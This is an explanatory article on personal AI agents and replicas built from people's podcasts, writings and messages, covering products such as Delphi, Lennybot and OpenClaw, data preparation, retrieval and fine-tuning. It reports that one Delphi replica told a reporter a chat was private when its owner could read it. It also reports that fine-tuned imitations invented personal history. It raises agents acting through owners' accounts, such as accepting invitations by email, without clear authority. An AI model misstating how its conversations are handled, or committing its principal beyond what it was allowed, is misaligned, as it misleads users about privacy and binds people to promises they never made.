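# Personal AI agents built from a person's own content: construction, behaviour and authority

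## What these agents are and who has built them

A personal AI agent built from someone's own content is a program that draws on material such as their podcasts, essays, messages and talks to answer questions in their voice or sometimes act on their behalf. Executives, podcast hosts, coaches and professors have been making them since about 2023.

Jeremy Allaire's agent is typical. Allaire is chief executive of Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he wanted a writing assistant, so he fed an AI program his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He called the result the "Jeremy Allaire skill" and used it to compose drafts. The drafts impressed him enough that he opened the program to his staff of more than 1,000, who can now try an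 idea on it before they bring it to him. In Allaire's own judgement, it captures how he thinks. The drafting tool became a stand-in for the chief executive with little change except in who used it.

Lenny Rachitsky hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers, many of whom want his advice. He sends some of them to his AI agent, Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day, by text or in a synthetic version of his voice. When a Straits Times reporter called it about an imaginary peanut brittle company and said the customers were children, it argued that the real customers were their parents. Rachitsky likes the bot, but he is not a neutral judge. He built it with software from Delphi and became an adviser to the company in 2025.

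Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation and host of the podcast *Moonshots*, has an agent called "Skippy". It runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its user's own computer and accounts. In Moonshots' *OpenClaw Explained* (2026), an episode recorded on 27 February, he says that Skippy sends him a morning briefing with a joke, the night's technology news and ten business ideas, and that the two exchange messages over the chat app Telegram. He does not mention giving it access to his email or calendar. In an April newsletter, *How AI Will "Feel" in 2 Years*, Diamandis (2026) reports that he had just connected Skippy to iMessage, WhatsApp, Google Drive, his calendar, his email and the meeting-notes app Granola. Both accounts are his own, and neither lists what Skippy may do with this access without asking him first.

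Diamandis has owned both of the main kinds of personal agent. Skippy does not pretend to be him, but another agent, "Peter Bot", did. His chief AI officer, Steve Brown, built Peter Bot from Diamandis's books and blogs and gave it a synthetic voice and face. Diamandis interviewed it in Moonshots' *A Conversation With My AI Clone on the Future of AI* (2023). Whether an agent pretends to be its owner matters for nearly everything else on this subject.

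### From language model to agent

All of these programs use a language model, which takes in text and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its developers run it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. To write a chatbot's reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, picks the next fragment, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

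The model works only from its parameters and its current input. Claude, the Anthropic model that Allaire used, may well have learned something about him from public writing during training. But it has no access to his internal memos unless someone adds them to its input, and it keeps nothing from earlier conversations unless other software saves them and adds them back. On its own, it can only produce text.

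An agent is a language model plus software that removes these limits. The software gives the model tools, which are commands such as "search the mailbox" or "open this web page". When the model's output contains one of these commands, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Memory consists of files that the software saves and loads again. The loop can run for many rounds on a single instruction, or on none, because a timer can start it. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who wrote OpenClaw when it had an earlier name, says in *Clawdbot* that his program improves on an ordinary chatbot by having a personality that the user defines, a memory, and a place on the user's laptop from which it can act. Alex Finn, the guest on the Moonshots episode, describes an agent more simply as a model with scheduling and a good memory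 system.

Steinberger gave the news agency AFP the example of checking in for a flight to Tokyo, reported in Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*. A chatbot could tell him how to check in, but an agent has to find the booking, open the airline's site, fill in the form and deal with whatever comes back, with each step depending on the result of the last. TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* illustrates the difference with email, which a chatbot helps to draft and an agent sends.

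The timer lets an agent act when nobody has spoken to it. In OpenClaw it is called the "heartbeat". The blogger Zvi writes in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* that scheduled tasks check in every 30 minutes by default, and that the user can choose other events that also start the program. An owner who has given an agent a goal and a heartbeat may come back to find it has done work he never explicitly asked for, which is the attraction for many owners.

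By this standard Lennybot is mostly a chatbot, since people report it doing almost nothing but talk. People in the industry call both kinds agents, and this loose usage does little harm as long as one asks what each system can do besides talk.

### Replicas and assistants

A replica speaks in the first person as a particular person. Lennybot, the Allaire skill and Peter Bot are replicas, which are also called clones, digital twins or AI doubles. A personal assistant agent, like Skippy, does tasks for someone without claiming to be them. If a conference organiser asked whether Diamandis was free on Thursday, an assistant would reply that Peter has a gap at three, while a replica would answer as Diamandis, "I'd love to come."

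*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a University of Illinois study that tests whether a program can pass for a specific individual among people who know him, draws the same distinction in different words. It uses *personalized* for tools customised for you, such as OpenClaw, and *personal* for agents that replicate your voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. The two adjectives are easy to confuse, which is a reason to prefer "assistant" and "replica", but the distinction is sound. It concerns what the builder is trying to make, not how closely the agent resembles the person or what it has permission to do.

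People can also have three distinct roles in relation to an agent. The person depicted is the one whose words and manner it draws on. The operator sets it up and runs it. The principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose authority it acts. Diamandis is the operator and principal of Skippy, which depicts nobody. Allaire is both the builder of an agent and the person it depicts.

The person an agent depicts and the person who operates it are often different people. The Straits Times reports that Sean Greenhalgh, a digital content manager at the cloud storage company Wasabi, made a video avatar of the head of sales, Jon Howes, for an internal meeting and put him on a horse in a cowboy costume. Delphi has put up a chatbot of Abraham Lincoln, who cannot authorise what it says.

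### Why the two kinds are merging

A good assistant has to imitate the person it works for to some degree. The Diamandis newsletter describes a future assistant that would prepare him for a board meeting by reading the documents, drafting talking points from his stated positions and booking a call with the finance chief about a discrepancy in the figures. Booking the call is ordinary assistant's work, but drafting the talking points requires some model of what Diamandis thinks, which is also what someone building a replica tries to create.

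Messaging apps can also make an agent look like a replica of its owner to the people it messages, even if the owner never set out to build one. Zvi quotes a warning from Rahul Sood that WhatsApp has no bot accounts, so a user who links an agent to WhatsApp links his own phone number. Every incoming message then becomes input to the agent, and a reply sent through that link would reach the other person from the user's number, under his name.

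Builders are also trying to give replicas the ability to act. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine a virtual chief of staff that answers your email as you would, without the recipients noticing. Sam Liang, who runs the transcription company Otter, said in Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) that he was double- and triple-booked and wanted a bot to go to meetings for him. Otter had a prototype at the time, and planned for it eventually to answer questions and join in the discussion as well as take notes.

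If somebody offered Rachitsky a speaking slot in March, Lennybot as it stands might answer that this sounds like fun, and nothing would follow. If the same software had control of his email account and calendar, that answer would go out from his address, the date would go into his diary, and the organiser would start selling tickets. The software would imitate him no better than before, but its answer would now look like a promise from him. Whether he owed anyone a speech would be a legal question about the agent's authority, but the organiser could not tell from the email that this authority was in question.

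Public figures are moving towards agents that both speak as their owners and act through their owners' accounts, but the combination is not yet established. According to published descriptions, the Allaire skill and Lennybot do little but talk, while Skippy has access to its owner's accounts but keeps its own name. Combining the two mostly requires a few connections that an owner can switch on in an afternoon, as Diamandis did.

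### Who sells them

Delphi, in San Francisco, is the best-known supplier of replicas. After a stroke left his grandfather barely able to communicate, co-founder Dara Ladjevardian turned the older man's memoir into a program he could question. That experience led him to start the company with Sam Spelsberg. A customer uploads writings, recordings and instructions, and Delphi turns them into a chatbot that converses by text or voice. The technology journalist Harry McCracken described the business as of June 2025 in *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*. It had 14 staff and was announcing a $16 million funding round led by the venture firm Sequoia Capital. A free account took up to 100,000 words of material and offered only text chat. Paid plans at $79, $399 and $2,499 a month added larger archives, voice and video calls, and analytics. Customers could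 charge for conversations and keep 85% or more of the proceeds.

Delphi's customers then included Arnold Schwarzenegger, the HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan and the relationship coach Matthew Hussey, whose company supplied 17 years of his material. Delphi asked each customer for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, to stop people from making replicas of others. It had also replaced the word "clone" with "digital mind" after a brainstorming session with its investors at Sequoia, one of whom thought "clone" sounded dystopian.

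Customers get a useful but imperfect likeness. McCracken found that Rachitsky's bot repeated phrases in a way that revealed it was a bot, though its hiring tips seemed solid. A replica can evidently also be wrong about basic facts of its own operation, such as who can read a chat. When the Axios reporter asked Ladjevardian's replica whether he could see their chat, it answered that the chat was private. When she asked Ladjevardian himself, he said that he could read it and that the replica's answer was probably a bug.

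Other companies sell related products. HeyGen and Synthesia make video avatars that copy a person's appearance. OpenClaw is an assistant that anyone can download, and a newer company called Town sells one that, according to Platformer, connects to a user's calendar and email, briefs them on the day and takes limited action for them.

People buy these agents mostly to save time, and sometimes to make money. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, charges $30 a month for access to a chatbot version of himself. The intended users don't always want the agent. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, told The Straits Times that he offered them meetings with his double, but they wanted to meet him instead.

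### What "trained on my podcasts" usually means

Owners tend to say that their agent is trained on their podcasts or books. Some builders do this literally, by fine-tuning a model on the person's material, which changes the model's parameters. More often, as far as an outsider can tell, builders leave the parameters unchanged and put the material into the model's input. Part of it goes into standing instructions, which are included in every session and describe who the model is supposed to be. The rest stays in an archive, and retrieval software finds the passages relevant to the current question and adds them to the input.

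Research provides the clearest evidence that builders more often put a person's content in the model's input. Wellyanto and colleagues note that earlier work on digital twins relied mainly on this method. One team used two hours of interview transcript, and another used the raw text of a 500-question survey. The system built by Wellyanto and colleagues combines written instructions with retrieval from ten years of one author's messages.

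Commercial builders publish less, so their methods have to be inferred from indirect evidence. Delphi's answers can link to the article or podcast they draw on, which is easy if the software has just looked up the passage and hard if the material has been absorbed into the model's parameters. Finn said on Moonshots that he was making a bot of himself from about 500 video transcripts, and that his agent had offered to set up a custom system for remembering them. He didn't mention retraining. Allaire calls his a "skill", which in the developer documentation Circle publishes for its own products means a package of context loaded into a model before it starts work. Judging only by its name, the Jeremy Allaire skill is probably of this type, in which case it consists of instructions and files, and the underlying model is the same Claude that everyone else uses.

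An owner who relies on retrieval can add last week's episode by adding a file, and can take back a remark by deleting the file that contains it, but the agent is only as current as the archive. McCracken's Delphi replica drew on more than 5,000 of his articles, podcasts and posts. Much of that material was about discontinued products, and the replica had no information about his opinion of the software Apple was about to release.

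## Preparing podcasts, writings and audience comments

Before an agent can use podcast recordings, the builder has to transcribe them, work out who said what, remove advertisements and repeats, date each passage, and mark remarks that the speaker didn't mean or no longer believes. Most of this work is clerical. Mistakes in it are hard to spot later because the agent repeats them as fluently as everything else.

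### From recording to labelled transcript

Speech-recognition software transcribes the podcasts. It tends to get the names of people and products wrong, and even a few of these errors matter, because a search for a company can miss a passage that misspells its name. The builder also has to decide how much to clean up the transcript. Deleting every "um" and false start makes it easier to search but removes some of the spoken style that made the podcast worth using. One solution is to keep a clean copy for searching and a verbatim copy as a sample of speech. Neither copy preserves tone of voice, so a sarcastic sentence will look sincere in both.

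Speaker separation, or diarization, comes next. Software groups speech by voice and labels each group, for example "Speaker A", and then someone adds the names. According to *Speaker Identification*, a help page from the transcription company Speak AI, the grouping works best when the voices are distinct, people talk one at a time, the audio is clear and each speaker has a microphone. Bolus's *Speaker Labeling* tells users of another tool to mark each speaker as host or guest by hand, even if they have to label the same person twice, which suggests that the software sometimes splits one voice into two.

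Naming the speakers in a transcript is now partly automatic. Brawer (2024), in *Automatic Speaker-Identification*, describes software from his company, PodcastAI, that infers a guest's name from the conversation and lets the podcaster accept or correct it. He says naming speakers by hand took up to a couple of minutes an episode, so an owner with 300 episodes could name every speaker in about ten hours. Checking that each sentence is attributed to the right speaker would take far longer. Hosts can avoid most of this problem in future episodes by recording each participant on a separate track, which Adobe's podcast studio allows, but this doesn't help with old episodes that survive only as a single mixed file.

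Attributing one passage to the wrong speaker can make a replica give advice that its owner rejects. Suppose Maria hosts a podcast about running small shops. Her guest, Tom, says he would never hire anyone over fifty for the till because they can't learn the software. Maria murmurs "right" as he starts, meaning only that she is listening, and when he finishes she says, "I don't agree with that at all." Their voices overlap at "right", and the software attributes Tom's whole opinion to Maria. A year later, a shopkeeper asks Maria's replica whom to hire. The system retrieves the passage because it closely matches the question, and the replica answers in Maria's synthetic voice that it would never hire anyone over fifty for the till.

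If the shopkeeper asks for a source, the replica can link to a real episode in which somebody expressed this view. Maria's objection is also in the archive, but a search may well miss it because it shares almost no words with the shopkeeper's question.

Errors of this kind matter most on interview shows, where guests supply much of the substance. Rachitsky has released the transcripts of more than 300 episodes. *How I built LennyRPG*, in Lenny's Newsletter, describes how a designer turned them into a game in which players battle the podcast's guests with product trivia. According to the software directory VideoSDK, a weak source, Lennybot in 2024 drew on the newsletter, the podcast and a selection of favourite online writings. If so, some of the advice Lennybot gives in Rachitsky's voice probably came from other people. A subscriber who wants hiring tips may not care, but the answers would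 be poor evidence of what Rachitsky himself thinks.

If a guest consents, it is better to keep their words under their own name than to delete them, because a host's "exactly" means nothing without the sentence before it. The replica also needs an instruction to credit guests for their words. Socialive, a video-software company, gives a similar reason for labelling speakers before a compliance review: a claim from the host carries more weight than the same claim from a guest.

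### Removing and marking

Advertisements that the host reads aloud are easy to miss because they are in the host's own voice. In a transcript, "I've slept on this mattress for three years and I love it" looks like a personal recommendation, but the sponsor may have written the line and may have stopped paying years ago. Builders should cut such passages or label them as advertising.

Public figures also repeat themselves, and the same anecdote can appear in a book, on a dozen podcasts and in clips from those podcasts. If the software retrieves five passages for each question, all five can be copies of that anecdote. In fine-tuning, each extra copy gives the anecdote more influence on the model's parameters. Still, someone who has told a story forty times probably thinks it matters, so a careful builder keeps the best version and records how often the story occurs.

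Filtering can remove nearly all of a data set. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with 438,975 Telegram messages for one part of *TwinVoice*, a test of how well language models imitate particular people. They selected very active users, dropped messages of fewer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), kept the tenth of the remainder with the most distinctive vocabulary, and removed near-duplicates, defined by a similarity score of 0.90. This left 6,150 messages, about 1.4% of the original number. The filter makes sense for a test, which needs messages that reveal something about the people who wrote them. It may be less suitable for building a replica, because it drops short replies such as "ha, fine" and "can't, sorry", which are a large part of how people text.

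Each passage that is kept needs the date on which the person said it, which may be years before anyone uploaded the file. In Sequoia Capital's *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian*, an interview on the site of one of Delphi's investors, Ladjevardian describes the store behind each of the company's replicas as an "adaptive temporal knowledge graph". This is a web of linked statements that changes as new material arrives, with weights for how likely the person is to say each thing. He wants customers eventually to be able to ask what they would have said about a subject at 23. Dates also let software prefer recent opinions, but a throwaway remark from last week shouldn't outrank a chapter from three years ago.

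Jokes and hypotheticals need their own labels. "If I ran Google I'd fire half the managers tomorrow" may be a joke, a thought experiment or a considered view, and the transcript alone may not show which. Interviewers' statements are especially hard to label, since interviewers often argue for positions they don't hold to draw a guest out. A language model can flag likely cases, but someone who knows the speaker should check them.

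Marking views the person has abandoned is better than deleting them, because people will ask about them. Suppose a podcast host spent 2021 predicting the end of offices and has since changed his mind. The replica may deny that he ever made the prediction if the builder deletes the old episodes, or keep defending it if the builder leaves them in unmarked. A dated note that he no longer believes it lets the replica answer correctly. Sometimes only he can write that note, since people often drop an opinion without announcing it. Published accounts of replicas include little about this stage, so it is hard to know how many builders add such notes.

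### What each kind of source can teach

Podcasts are the best source for how a person talks and what positions they take in public. Episodes the person hosts are less useful for building a replica, because hosts mostly ask questions and a replica mostly has to answer them. Ten guest appearances may teach a replica more about answering than a hundred hosted episodes.

Books contain considered arguments, with the qualifications that people leave out when they talk. But editors and sometimes ghostwriters have worked on the prose, so a replica that takes its style from a book may answer a casual question with something that reads like a page from the book.

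Private messages show how a person writes day to day, including how long their replies are, how they say no, and how differently they write to a colleague and a brother. The messages also contain a lot of other people's private information, and some of the habits in them suit only one relationship. For example, a replica that learned to tease from someone's messages to his brother should not tease his investors.

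Du and colleagues found that the models they tested imitated characters from novels better than real people on social media or in chats. Across the whole test, the models were strongest on word choice and consistency of opinion and weakest on tone and on recalling details from the person's history. The comparison between settings is rough because the team constructed the wrong answers differently for each one. The chat messages, which were meant to represent private conversation, also came from Telegram channels, a weak substitute for texts between two friends. The results tentatively suggest that a replica built from a public archive will get the person's opinions right more often than their manner.

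A person's public archive contains little about how they make private decisions. It includes the talks they gave but not the invitations they turned down, or the fee that would have changed their mind. It rarely shows whether they would pay $300 to save an hour, how they choose between a board meeting and a school play, or how they treat an assistant who has made a mistake. A replica that only discusses product strategy can manage without this information, but an agent that handles its principal's calendar and money needs it constantly. The builder has to ask for it, because the person never discusses these things on air and more episodes won't supply it. Delphi lets customers answer questions about themselves, and the makers of a Hungarian podcast recorded private conversations for this purpose.

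### The Karizma podcast

In February 2026 Imre Bolya, who hosts the Karizma podcast, released an episode with a digital double of himself as the guest. The Hungarian newspaper Bors reports that the AI specialist Gergely Horváth led the work, which took about three months. The source material was all 131 episodes to date, Bolya's book, his articles, his YouTube material and four hours of private conversation recorded for the project. A language model wrote the answers, voice-cloning software spoke them, and a third program generated the video. According to the newspaper, the difficulty was getting the three to work together so that the conversation felt human.

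If a typical episode runs for an hour, the private recordings made up only about 3% of the audio. They may still have been the most valuable part, because the team could choose questions that Bolya had never faced on air. Horváth also kept the double in a closed system, off public platforms, so strangers could not question it freely. This limited the harm a mislabelled passage could do.

Bolya thinks his double's voice is about 90% like his own and its appearance 70% to 80%. He also claims that its answers are based on his earlier positions and not invented, but the article describes no test of this and doesn't explain how the team separated his words from his guests' across the 131 episodes. His father watched the recording and said it was too much for him, which is some evidence that the double resembles Bolya, but not that it represents his opinions accurately.

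### What the audience contributes

Comments under a video or post contain several kinds of evidence, which a builder should separate before using any of them. The person's own replies are some of the best material in the archive, because each one pairs a stranger's remark with the person's actual answer, and a replica has to answer strangers in the same way. Everyone else's comments are evidence only about the audience. Their questions and objections show what people want to know and where they think the person is wrong.

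Mixing these comments into the person's own material moves the agent towards what its audience already wants to hear. Retrieval selects passages that resemble the question, and a fan's comment often resembles a fan's question more closely than anything the host has said does. Suppose a follower asks an investor's replica whether to sell a falling stock. The investor's own view is in a forty-minute discussion of tax and risk, while a popular comment reads "never sell, just hold". The comment matches better, so the software places it in the model's input, and the replica tells the follower to hold. Fine-tuning on comments would have a similar effect, because the model would learn to write like the fans. If the builder keeps only comments with many likes, the selection favours whatever was popular with the audience.

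In July 2024, Meta began letting Instagram creators set up an AI as an extension of themselves to answer common messages and story replies. The Keyword's *Meta launches AI Studio for custom Instagram chatbots* quotes Connor Hayes, the Meta vice president responsible, as saying that these AIs could draw on creators' own comments, their captions, transcripts of their Reels (short videos), and any instructions or links they added. His description does not include followers' comments, and leaving them out appears to be the right choice. According to Meta (2024), creators could also list topics to avoid, choose whom the AI replied to and turn automatic replies off, and Meta labelled the replies as coming from an AI.

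On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating new AI characters in this product or editing existing ones. Existing characters stay active, and Meta is moving them to newer models. The restriction seems to cover creators' own AIs. If it does, a creator who changes her mind can no longer correct the AI that speaks for her. The marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer reports in *Meta goes all-in on AI, from creator tools to content review* that Meta is also testing an app that drafts replies to comments in the creator's voice, for the creator to approve before posting.

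The fullest account of how a team used audience questions comes from Takahiro Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, ran without a party and won more than 150,000 votes. His campaign built an avatar, AI Anno, that took questions by phone and on a continuous YouTube livestream. It answered 8,600 questions in 17 days, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. blu3mo's *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, a summary of a talk by the avatar's developers, gives about 7,400 in 16 days, which may be an earlier count.

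Most of the answers came from a 93-page policy document. When the document had too little on a subject, AI Anno gave a fixed reply, apologising that it was still learning and could not answer. *【都知事候補 #安野たかひろ #AIあんの 】GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類* (志水, 2024), by a member of the campaign's technical team, explains how the team handled the questions that got this reply. They first had a language model, GPT-4o, generate topic categories for the questions in batches of 15. Because its input never held more than 15 questions, the model produced about 200 main categories. The team then had it merge these into seven, with three subtopics each, adjusted the list by hand and ran the questions through again to sort them. The sorted questions went to specialists in each field to write new answers, so voters' questions determined which gaps the campaign tried to fill.

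Anno's party, Team Mirai, worked in a similar way on a larger scale in Japan's 2026 election. *Team Mirai and Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the party's AI app collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions from voters. After considering them, the party kept its contrarian position on the sales tax, the biggest issue of the campaign. An agent that treated the suggestions as Anno's own words might well have abandoned that position.

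Delphi's customers can also search their replicas' conversations to learn what people ask. Ladjevardian gives the example of a host asking what to talk about on the next podcast, based on the past thousand conversations. If the host takes the suggestion, the new episode joins the archive, so the audience influences the replica, but only through what the host chose to say.

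## Putting the archive into a language model

A builder can use a clean archive to shape a language model's replies by writing a profile of the person for the standing instructions, retrieving passages from the archive for each reply, or fine-tuning the model on examples of the person talking. The best research systems for imitating people combine at least two of these methods.

### A written profile

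A profile of Maria, the imaginary small-shop podcaster, might record that she has owned two shops, talks in short sentences, likes to hire people who have worked a till, and won't recommend a supplier she hasn't used. Maria can read it in a minute and correct any mistakes, so a profile is the easiest of the three for an owner to check.

A language model can also write the profile. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, had a model compress each user's history into about 250 tokens containing a summary of preferences, a few examples and some rules of thumb. The model then used the profile to answer past cases, compared its answers with the user's real choices, and rewrote the profile to fix its mistakes. It kept a revision only if the revision performed no worse. Nearly all the benefit came from the first draft, so an owner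 probably gains little by having a model revise the same profile repeatedly.

The team compared these profiles with retrieval, using the same small model throughout. When predicting which of 15 categories a user would file a news article under, the model was right 64.5% of the time with no information about the user, about 75% with the profile, and 76.5% with the five most relevant items from the user's history. The gap between the profile and retrieval was small enough to be chance. Retrieval did better when the model predicted how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product. The average error was 0.455 stars with the profile, 0.285 with five past reviews and 0.250 with twenty. A profile can describe someone as a harsh critic, but the model apparently needs to see real reviews to predict whether that person would give a product three stars or four.

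Nobody was trying to build replicas of these users, so the results are only suggestive for personal agents. If the pattern carries over, a profile may be enough for an agent to guess which of three invitations its principal would accept, but too vague for it to guess what fee she would ask for.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of how well language models mimic 500 survey participants, notes that earlier models of this kind were sensitive to how the builder placed personal information in the prompt, how much there was, and whether the model reasoned before answering. It found no published study that systematically compared combinations of these factors, so a builder whose profile works badly has to rely mostly on trial and error.

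### Retrieval from an indexed archive

To prepare the archive for retrieval, software cuts it into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens each. If the chunks are too short, they lose their context, so a search can return "I'd never do that again" without the mistake it refers to. If they are too long, each one mixes several subjects.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage about "finding someone for the till" should be close to a question about hiring, even if they share no words.

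When somebody asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The software calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if each vector has only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same question and a chunk at (4, −3) score 0.

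The software ranks the chunks by score and keeps the best. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. They kept the top five chunks, dropping near-duplicates and any that scored below 0.35. Without a minimum score, the software always returns its full quota of chunks, even when none is relevant to the question.

Last, the software assembles the prompt. It typically puts the standing instructions and any profile first, then the retrieved chunks, then the conversation so far and the new message. The model writes a reply, and the software can run the search again for the next message.

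Suppose, as an invented example, that Maria has recorded 300 hours of her own speech at 150 words a minute. That is 2.7 million words, or about 3.6 million tokens. Software that splits the transcript into 500-token chunks produces about 7,200 of them, each covering two and a half minutes of speech. If it retrieves 50 chunks, the model gets 25,000 tokens, or roughly two hours of speech, which is about 0.7% of the archive.

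Two hours is enough if a single chunk contains the answer, such as what Maria paid for her first shop. But suppose a listener asks how her views on hiring have changed, and 600 chunks touch on hiring. The software returns the 50 that most resemble the wording of the question, and these may all come from the same year. The model then uses a twelfth of the evidence to describe how her views developed, and nothing in its reply shows that the rest was left out. A question like "What advice do you give most often?" is even harder to answer, because no particular passage resembles it.

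This is a general weakness of retrieval. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the method as excellent for questions that a few documents can answer and poor for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. One remedy is to summarise the archive in advance. In GraphRAG, introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024), a language model extracts from every chunk the people and things in it, the relationships between them and the claims about them. Software links these into a graph and divides it into clusters, and the model summarises each cluster. To answer a question, the model works through the summaries and combines what it finds. In the developers' first tests, this gave much more comprehensive and varied answers than ordinary retrieval.

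A podcaster can get some of the same benefit more simply. If Maria's 300 hours are 300 episodes, a dated summary of 150 tokens for each comes to 45,000 tokens, which many current models can take in at once. But because a model writes the summaries, a replica that answers from them is paraphrasing a paraphrase, and any mistake in a summary will turn up in every answer that relies on it.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had a related problem when they tried to imitate people from their text messages. Ordinary retrieval often returned memories that were out of date or made little sense without the surrounding conversation. So they had a model turn conversations into dated memories, group related memories into larger ones, and group those under headings such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". The headings stay in the input of a second model, which opens the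 ones that seem relevant and passes a summary of up to seven memories to the model that writes the replies.

### Fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the builder turns the archive into examples, each with an input and the person's actual reply. Shi and colleagues made theirs from text conversations, treating messages after a gap of more than six hours as a new conversation. The input was everything up to a certain point, and the target was the person's next message. Their full data sets averaged 13,000 examples per person, with replies of about 20 tokens.

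With podcasts, the interviewer's question is the natural input and the guest's answer is the target, so Maria's builder would mostly use her appearances on other people's shows. The builder can also label features of speech that a plain transcript leaves out. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on transcripts labelled for pause length and talking speed.

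Training then works much as it did when the developers first built the model, except that the model now learns to predict the person's replies. After several passes through the examples, it tends to write like the person even when its input contains no sample of their writing.

Adjusting every parameter (full fine-tuning) can damage the model's general abilities, so builders often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. A language model's parameters are arranged in large tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at the setting Shi and colleagues used trains two thin tables with 65,536 numbers in total. Multiplying the thin tables together produces a correction to the large one. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made their imitation substantially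 worse. Shi and colleagues noticed that LoRA reduced the tendency to change the subject at random, and they put the computing cost of their approach at less than $5.

Fine-tuning teaches a model a person's style better than facts about them. In one chat that Shi and colleagues reproduce, a tester asked about the first expensive thing his friend had bought. The fine-tuned model, which had no access to stored memories, claimed to have bought a 4K camera and sold it again. The tester was fairly sure he was talking to his friend because the style was right, though he couldn't remember the friend ever being interested in photography. A tester asked another model, which did have access to memories, which class it had skipped. It replied that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it hadn't skipped any, and the tester gave it the top score for seeming human.

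The fine-tuned models also jumped between topics more than the others. Shi and colleagues suspect the training data, since people often text about things outside the conversation, such as a match on television. The messages then contain the change of subject but not its cause. Training on podcasts may cause less of this, because the speakers mostly respond to each other.

An owner who wants the agent to link to its sources needs retrieval as well.

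### Inside the Personal Imitation Game system

Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate Wellyanto, using a profile and retrieval. It is useful to examine because the team published the whole prompt template and the size of each part.

They started with 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, collected from Facebook Messenger, iMessage, Instagram, WhatsApp and two dating apps. Wellyanto had sent 38.9% of them. The rest came from the people he was talking to and showed what he was replying to. He also took a 120-item personality test, which took about 20 minutes, wrote a description of his writing style, and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography. The software turned the test scores into phrases, so a score of 5 out of 20 for assertiveness would become "a bit unassertive".

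The team cut the messages into 500-token chunks and indexed them, which took about four hours. Each time a message arrived, the software used the current chat as its search query, retrieved the 50 closest chunks and built a prompt of about 31,000 tokens.

| Part of the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 |
| State of the game, including the chat so far | 130 |
| Personality scores | 400 |
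| Style profile | 600 |
| Autobiography | 3,300 |
| Retrieved messages | 25,000 |

The retrieved messages make up about four-fifths of the prompt, but they may have contributed less information about Wellyanto's life than their share suggests. The players had to discuss imaginary emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Wellyanto had probably never texted his friends about such things, so the messages probably served mostly as samples of how he writes. The team found that basic biographical facts rarely appear in chat logs, since friends already know them, and that the autobiography seemed to fill the gap.

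The style profile helped with details the model misread. For example, the model treated Wellyanto's "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, as a typo until the profile explained it. The personality scores seemed least useful, and mainly offset the model's default politeness. Some instructions had little effect. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to repeat earlier messages, but several people who chatted with the model still complained of repetition.

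The agent's tone depended heavily on which messages it retrieved. An early prototype that retrieved only from WhatsApp, where Wellyanto talks to his family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only Tinder was aggressively flirty. The final version pooled all the platforms, which avoids both extremes but gives the model no systematic way to match its manner to the person it is talking to. A builder who has labelled each conversation by relationship could search only conversations from similar relationships, and the team suggests exploring something like this in future systems.

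The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepted up to a million tokens of input and that Google has since retired. Each call cost 3.9 cents. At the same price per token, filling the whole input would have cost about $1.25 a reply, and less than a third of Maria's archive would have fit.

Wellyanto and colleagues chose 500 tokens and 50 chunks without trying alternatives, so there is little basis for recommending either setting. Guo and colleagues retrieved only five passages. Wellyanto and colleagues also didn't remove parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered, and they acknowledge that the instructions and profile might have produced much of the effect without the archive. It is therefore unclear how much of any success the system had with his friends came from the ten years of messages.

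### Comparing the methods

The two best comparisons, by Shi and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, concern private individuals' text messages, so they apply only indirectly to public figures and podcasts.

Shi and colleagues had 114 people hold three-minute chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, and then say which it was. The testers mistook the best fine-tuned model for the real person in 44% of its chats. This was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the layered memory described above. They mistook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that relied on prompting alone, for the real person in 25% of its chats, and GPT-4o in only 5%. They correctly identified the real people in 71% of theirs. The prompted models used the same memory system but sounded too polished, and even Claude, which adopted abbreviations and emojis, was too enthusiastic.

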